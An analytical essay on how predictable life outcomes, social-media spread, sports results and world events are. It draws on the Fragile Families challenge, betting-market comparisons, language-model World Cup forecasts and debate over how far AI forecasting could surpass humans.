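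The Fragile Families study follows children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. It collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, from parents, carers, teachers and eventually the children themselves. In 2017, before releasing the age-15 data, the organisers invited other researchers to predict six of the outcomes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results from 160 teams. The teams had 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families and could learn from the outcomes of half of them. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

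They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

An R² of 0 means the predictions do no better than always predicting the average, and an R² of 1 means they are perfect. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average squared error is the Brier score. If one family in ten were evicted, always predicting 10% would give a Brier score of 0.09, and predictions with an R² of 0.05 would give 0.0855.

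The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the household's material hardship, but only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes: the child's grit, the household's eviction, and the main carer's job loss and participation in job training. For grades, the winning R² was 0.19, which means the typical error was only 10% smaller than if every child had been predicted to get the average grade.

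A model with four variables did nearly as well. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus the outcome or a close proxy, measured when the child was nine. Many of the 160 entries did worse than this model.

The entries also made similar predictions. The two most different sets were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, so combining them hardly helped. The error depended far more on the family than on the method, and every team predicted poorly for certain children, typically those with unusually high or low grades.

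### What the survey missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out why. They deliberately included many children whose grades the winning model had badly overestimated or underestimated. To organise what they heard, they split the squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

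Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people. These correspond to p(1 − p) and (f − p)² for a single event, but here "irreducible" means only that nobody could remove the error using this survey.

The table gives three of the cases, with the researchers' pseudonyms. Grades run from 1.00 to 4.00.

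| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that term's online classes in the basement, often playing video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and several relatives helped to look after her |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was much worse than "not very close", the lowest answer on offer |

Charles moved to the basement after the age-nine interviews, so no survey at that age could have recorded it. A better survey could have recorded Lola's helpers and Hennessey's trouble at home. Part of the irreducible error therefore came from missing information rather than chance.

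But the missing facts were different for each family, so the interviews did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. One boy's landlord, for instance, built him a home gym because the boy loved fitness. Families can usually find a reason for a bad school year afterwards, so these stories are better evidence of what kinds of things matter than of how much error each kind causes.

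Adding variables also makes a model harder to train. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a hypothetical expert who narrows the survey to 1,000 variables and lets them interact only in pairs. The model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the challenge had only 2,121 families to learn from. Data on more families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. The irreducible error would fall with more variables, though the learning error could then rise.

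Some researchers blamed the small sample, according to *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024). A later Dutch contest partly tested this by asking teams to predict who would have a child. A small survey produced better predictions than much larger government registers, largely because it had asked people whether they intended to have children.

### Predicting 484 outcomes instead of six

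The six outcomes in the challenge might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than always predicting the average.

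They compared each result with a simple model that used only one variable, which a program picked. The median gain in R² from the extra variables and computing was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the gain was only 0.06.

Height was an apparent exception. The best model had an R² of 0.62, while the one-variable model, which used only the child's sex, had 0.33. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height ranking at age nine, the simple model also reached 0.62. Household income, with an R² of 0.53, was also among the most predictable outcomes. Such outcomes change slowly, so an earlier measurement helps a lot in predicting them. Scales combining several answers were easier to predict than single answers (a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02), probably because chance variation in the separate answers partly cancels out.

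These tests were easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the models learned from children of the same age in the same years as those they were tested on, whereas a model in use has to apply patterns from one period to a later one. But both studies used fairly standard machine learning. Newer methods, such as models pretrained on many other data tables, might do better, and Cantrell and colleagues leave that question open.

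### How far a post will spread

Twitter offers far more cases than a family survey. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) chose it for *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* because of that scale and the detailed records of each case. They tried to predict how many times users would share a post, using only information available before it appeared. Their best model explained less than half of the variance, even though its inputs included how identical content had spread before.

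They excluded "peeking", watching the start of a process and then predicting the rest. Anyone who knows a film's opening-weekend takings can predict the total much better than someone who has read only the script. Forecasting tournaments that let people update their forecasts reward a good deal of peeking, so a low error score late in a question is little evidence of how predictable the event was at the beginning.

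Martin and colleagues describe the limit in terms of skill and luck. "Skill" covers everything lasting about a post that affects its success, and "luck" covers the rest. If F is the share of the variance that remains among posts of equal skill, then the best possible R² is

1 − F

F ranges from 0, when outcomes depend only on skill and perfect prediction is possible, to 1, when they depend only on luck and the best forecaster can only predict the average. Nobody can observe skill directly, so F is unknown for real posts.

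They therefore simulated posts spreading through an artificial network in which they knew everything. With perfect knowledge and posts of equal quality, predictions could be much more accurate than any made on Twitter. But a small error in judging a post's quality, or slight differences in quality between posts, greatly lowered the limit on accuracy. They concluded that the realistic limit is close to what their model had achieved.

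The simulation shows that small errors in knowledge can make predictions much less accurate, which fits the butterfly effect in weather. It is weaker evidence about the limit of prediction on Twitter itself, because its relevance there depends on how closely the artificial network resembles the real one. Martin and colleagues also point to an earlier model that explained about a third of the variance but was almost perfectly calibrated, and they infer that its errors came at least partly from chance. Calibration can't establish this, because even a constant forecast of the base rate is perfectly calibrated.

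### Betting markets and a three-number formula

In *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), Goel, Reeves and colleagues asked how much more accurate prediction markets are than simple statistics, using data on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films.

Their football formula needs three numbers. If R is the share of its last 16 games that each team has won, the home team's chance of winning is

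0.58 + (R_home − R_away)/2

The 0.58 is the share of games that home teams win. If the home team has won 10 of its last 16 games and the visiting team has won 6 of its last 16, the home team's estimated chance of winning is 0.58 + 0.125, or about 70%. The formula leaves out injuries, weather and everything else about the game.

| Method | Typical error in the final margin, in points | Brier score for the winner |
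|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 14.5 | 0.24 |
| Home advantage and recent results | 13.7 | 0.22 |
| Average of entrants in an online contest | 13.4 | 0.22 |
| Betting markets | 13.3 | 0.21 |

The markets' error was only 3% smaller than the formula's. For films, according to Astral Codex Ten, the markets' error was 6% smaller than the error of a model based on how many screens would show the film and how often people had searched for it on Google. Goel and colleagues concluded that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

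Scott Alexander replies that the same numbers can look large. Learning which teams are playing, and how good they are, reduces the error by 0.8 points. Moving from the formula to the market reduces it by another 0.4 points, half as much as the first reduction. (He calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The film figures are on a logarithmic scale, so a modest change can mean millions of dollars.

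He also argues that sport is a poor guide to other subjects because leagues try to keep games unpredictable. They use salary caps and drafts to spread talent evenly between teams, since few people would watch a contest whose winner they already knew. The 2010 study had partly tested this by looking only at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The market's error was still just 2 to 4% smaller than the formula's. But these games were still between professional teams under the same rules, so they were far less one-sided than many political questions.

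For politics, Alexander compares how much good forecasters improve on always saying 50%. The markets in the football study improved the Brier score by about 0.04, while the Pro Forecasters on Metaculus improved it by 0.13. Forecasters have therefore already removed about three times as much error as the football results suggest is possible.

Much of that 0.13 improvement may need little skill, however. On the yes-or-no questions in the US intelligence tournament, always saying 20% would have scored 0.16. If Metaculus questions are similar, a single base rate like this would account for 0.09 of the improvement. The comparison shows that political questions are easier to predict on average than football games, but it doesn't show how much the best forecasts could still improve.

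### Language models at the World Cup

*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models with far more information could do better at sport. Six leading models predicted all 104 matches of the football World Cup in summer 2026, each before kick-off. The models could search the web and read a file on both teams that the researchers kept up to date. On average, they picked the right result (home win, draw or away win after 90 minutes) 63.9% of the time. Always picking the bookmakers' favourite would have been right 64.4% of the time.

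The models picked the favourite in 86 to 90% of matches, so their reading gave them little information that the odds did not already contain. They agreed with one another in 76% of matches, and a majority vote was right 65.4% of the time, hardly better than the average model.

The team files nearly doubled in length during the tournament, but the predictions did not improve. This suggests that a lack of information about the teams was not the main obstacle.

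| Stage | Matches | Models' average accuracy | Bookmakers' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group stage | 72 | 64% | 64% |
| Round of 32 | 16 | 87% | 81% |
| Round of 16 | 8 | 52% | 75% |
| Quarter-finals onwards | 8 | 27% | 25% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy depended on how lopsided a match was, not on how much information the models had about it. This is plausible because strong teams meet weak ones in the early rounds and one another at the end. But the last row contains only eight matches, three of which were draws after 90 minutes. The models and the bookmakers also did about equally badly in the semi-finals, but there were only two, and if each favourite had an even chance, both would fail to win one time in four. The table also uses the round as a stand-in for how close a match was. The explanation doesn't fit the models' poor results in the round of 16, where the favourites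 did well.

The models had to name a single result for each match, so the test can't show how well they estimated the odds. A draw is seldom the most likely of the three results in a match, so even a forecaster with perfect probabilities would rarely pick one. Predicting between 8 and 14 draws when 27 occurred, as the models did, is therefore not necessarily a mistake. A Brier score would have distinguished a model that gave those draws a 30% chance from one that gave them 5%.

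In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) asked ten AI assistants how confident they were and found that the more confident assistants were no more accurate. But the correlation (−0.06) is based on only ten assistants, so the true relationship could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive.

### Why a low score does not prove a limit

All these studies measured what particular methods achieved with particular data. An R² of 0.19 for grades shows that grades are at least that predictable, but better methods or data might predict them more accurately. For example, long stretches of the digits of π look random to ordinary statistical tests, so a model trained on a stretch from an unknown place in the number would probably predict the next digits no better than chance, while someone who recognised where the digits came from could predict all the digits that follow.

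Because 160 teams tried, Salganik and colleagues can rule out the weakness of any one team as an explanation, but not a weakness that all the teams shared, such as survey questions that missed what mattered. The similarity of the entries is evidence that the methods had extracted most of what they could from those data, but not evidence about what could be predicted with data that the survey never collected.

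For families, football and films, a few obvious facts gave most of the accuracy and large efforts added little. That pattern still makes it less likely that a slightly cleverer model of the same kind would achieve a breakthrough. But the three studies are not entirely independent, because the sociologist Duncan Watts co-authored all of them and they all compare complicated methods with simple ones.

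The Dutch fertility result shows that a plateau in accuracy may reflect missing data rather than a limit on what can be predicted. A researcher with only the registers might have concluded that births could hardly be predicted any better, but adding one well-chosen question about people's plans improved the predictions.

### Alexander's three anchors

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the football study, expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. Alexander gives 70-30 odds that AI will go far beyond top humans. To quantify "far beyond", he uses a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, professional human forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, scores 40 to 50.

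He then takes three past advances, which he calls anchors, and asks what would happen if the best AI improved on the best people by as much.

The first is the step from simple statistics to prediction markets in the 2010 study. Reducing typical error by 6% reduces squared error by about 12%. Adding 12% of the distance from Samotsvety's 50 to 100 gives 56, which is Alexander's figure.

The second anchor is Samotsvety's lead over other professional forecasters, which is 15 points if Samotsvety scores 50. Adding another 15 points to that score gives 65.

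The third estimate comes from chess. A computer first beat the world champion in 1997, when a one-pawn handicap would have let the human win. Computers can now give away the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three, which he equates to three times the difference between a world champion and an average grandmaster. He treats Samotsvety as the champion and the professional forecasters as the grandmasters, and gets a score of around 85.

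Some readers of a draft objected that a chess program can practise against itself millions of times, which a forecaster can't do. Alexander answers that he uses chess to estimate how far top humans are from perfect play, not how easily AI could get there. A more serious difference is that chess involves no chance, so a player who makes no mistakes never loses a winning position. Forecasters get many events wrong even when they make no mistakes. The gap between champions and perfection in chess is therefore weak evidence of the gap in forecasting.

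### Testing the conversions

The results depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. Its score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, and a reviewer told Alexander that 40 was more realistic. At 40, Samotsvety's lead over professional forecasters shrinks from 15 points to 5.

| Anchor | Alexander's score | Rough score if Samotsvety is at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics to markets | 56 | 47 |
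| Professional forecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 45 |
| Human to computer chess | 85 | 55 |

The last column repeats the reasoning above with the lower starting point. It can only be approximate, partly because Alexander doesn't give all his arithmetic (adding three 15-point leads to 50 would give 95, not 85). But changing one disputed input brings all three anchors below his lowest original score.

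Alexander converts the scores of 56, 65 and 85 into average forecasts of 54%, 56% and 62% for events that had a market probability of 50% and then happened. The AI's average forecast for these events would therefore be 4 to 12 points closer to the truth than the market's.

These numbers sound smaller than they are, because they average over the AI's good and bad calls. Imagine a calibrated AI that gives 64% to half of the events that the market puts at 50%, and 36% to the other half. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group and 36% from the second, so its average forecast for them is

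0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%

An AI that moves the market only 4 points towards the truth on average may therefore disagree with the market by 14 points each time. By the same reasoning, 56% corresponds to forecasts of 67% or 33%, and 62% to forecasts of about 74% or 26%. Anyone trading on accurate forecasts that differed this much from the market's could make a fortune while the differences lasted.

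The conversion from scores to percentages also has a problem. A perfect forecaster, with a score of about 100, would give a probability of 100% to every event that happens. On Alexander's figures, raising the score from 50 to 85 adds 12 percentage points, which leaves 38 for the last 15 points of score. That could be right if the scale curves sharply near the top, but Alexander justifies using the scale by saying that most of its curvature lies below zero. If it were linear from 50 upwards, and gains were spread evenly over easy and hard questions, the three scores would correspond to 56%, 65% and 85%.

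So the gains are much smaller under a more sceptical view of Samotsvety and much larger on a straighter scale. Alexander openly describes parts of the calculation as napkin maths that relied increasingly on AI. The anchors are useful for showing how to turn a vague disagreement into numbers, but they are not evidence about how predictable the world is, since none of them measures it.

The lowest anchor can at least be compared with results. On questions that the market puts at 50%, it implies a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's, a gap that should be detectable with a few hundred questions. Cassi's forecasting system was 0.022 ahead of the market on ForecastBench in August 2026, across questions of all kinds, but that lead was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of forecasters tested. If similar leads persist on new questions, AI will already have reached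 the lowest anchor.

It is less clear who would then have won the argument. Reeves could call an average of 54% slightly superhuman, and Alexander says he would find that result exciting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would not "meaningfully" outperform trained people on geopolitics could be disputed in the same way. The near ties between people and AI in 2026 are consistent with the prediction so far, but an AI lead of 0.02 sustained over several hundred political questions would count against it on most readings of "meaningfully". Narayanan also co-wrote the Fragile Families paper with many others, and its results fit his view.

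### Does uncertainty limit intelligence?

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a broader argument that Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, made in 2016. A forecaster has to simplify the world, and the resulting errors grow as the forecast extends further ahead. Making the model more exact requires exponentially more computing. Beyond some horizon, uncertainty dominates the forecast and extra computing no longer helps. Since intelligent decisions depend on predicting their consequences, Lawrence concludes that there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

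Kaj Sotala, who wrote the paper, accepts that prediction has limits but replies that people may be far from them. The same reply applies to the chaos argument about weather, because neither argument shows how far people are from the limit.

Sotala offers indirect evidence that the distance may be large. He cites a 1992 comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters performed well, while intelligence analysts, parole officers and stockbrokers performed badly. The first group gets quick, clear feedback on similar tasks, whereas an intelligence analyst may never learn whether a judgment was right. Some of the analysts' errors may therefore come from a lack of practice, which a machine could partly make up for by training on thousands of past events. But the analysts' subjects may also be harder to predict, and the comparison can't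 separate the two explanations.

The revised version of Sotala's paper treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions will best achieve a goal. This makes prediction central to intelligence without requiring precise forecasts of everything. In poker, for example, nobody can predict the next card, but a player who judges the odds slightly better than everyone else at the table will usually win money from them.

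### Replaying history in a game

The disagreement persists because history happens only once, so nobody can observe how likely an event was. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which players build cities, trade and fight wars over thousands of years. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers can replay a saved game from the same point as often as they like and see the whole distribution of outcomes.

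Suppose researchers save a game at turn 100 and ask whether Rome will lose its capital by turn 150. They replay those 50 turns 1,000 times, and Rome loses its capital in 300 of the replays. The true chance is then about 30%, with a sampling error of 1.4 percentage points. The best possible expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. A forecaster who said 45% would have an expected score of 0.2325, and the researchers would know that 0.0225 of it was avoidable. In a real tournament, they would see only whether Rome lost its capital the one time the game was played.

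They can also load the same save, change one thing and replay both versions many times. If Rome loses its capital in 30% of the original games and 20% of the games where it builds a wall, the wall caused the difference. Such a clean test is seldom possible in real history, because countries that build walls usually have other reasons to fear an attack.

The limit still depends on what the forecaster knows. Replaying one save gives the chance of an event given everything in the game, including armies hidden from view. A forecaster who has read only a report on the visible parts of the map can't be expected to match that. To find that forecaster's limit, researchers would have to replay many different games that would have produced the same report. Comparing the two limits would show how much of the uncertainty comes from missing information and how much from chance, which the family survey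 could not show.

The amount of luck in Freeciv depends on its designers and on the programs that play it, so a limit measured there can't be applied to elections or wars. Researchers could instead use the game to test how people infer limits in the real world. They could let several AI systems and human forecasters improve until their scores level off together, then check how far those scores are from the known limit. If the scores usually level off well short of it, a shared plateau on ForecastBench would be poor evidence that forecasting had reached its limit.
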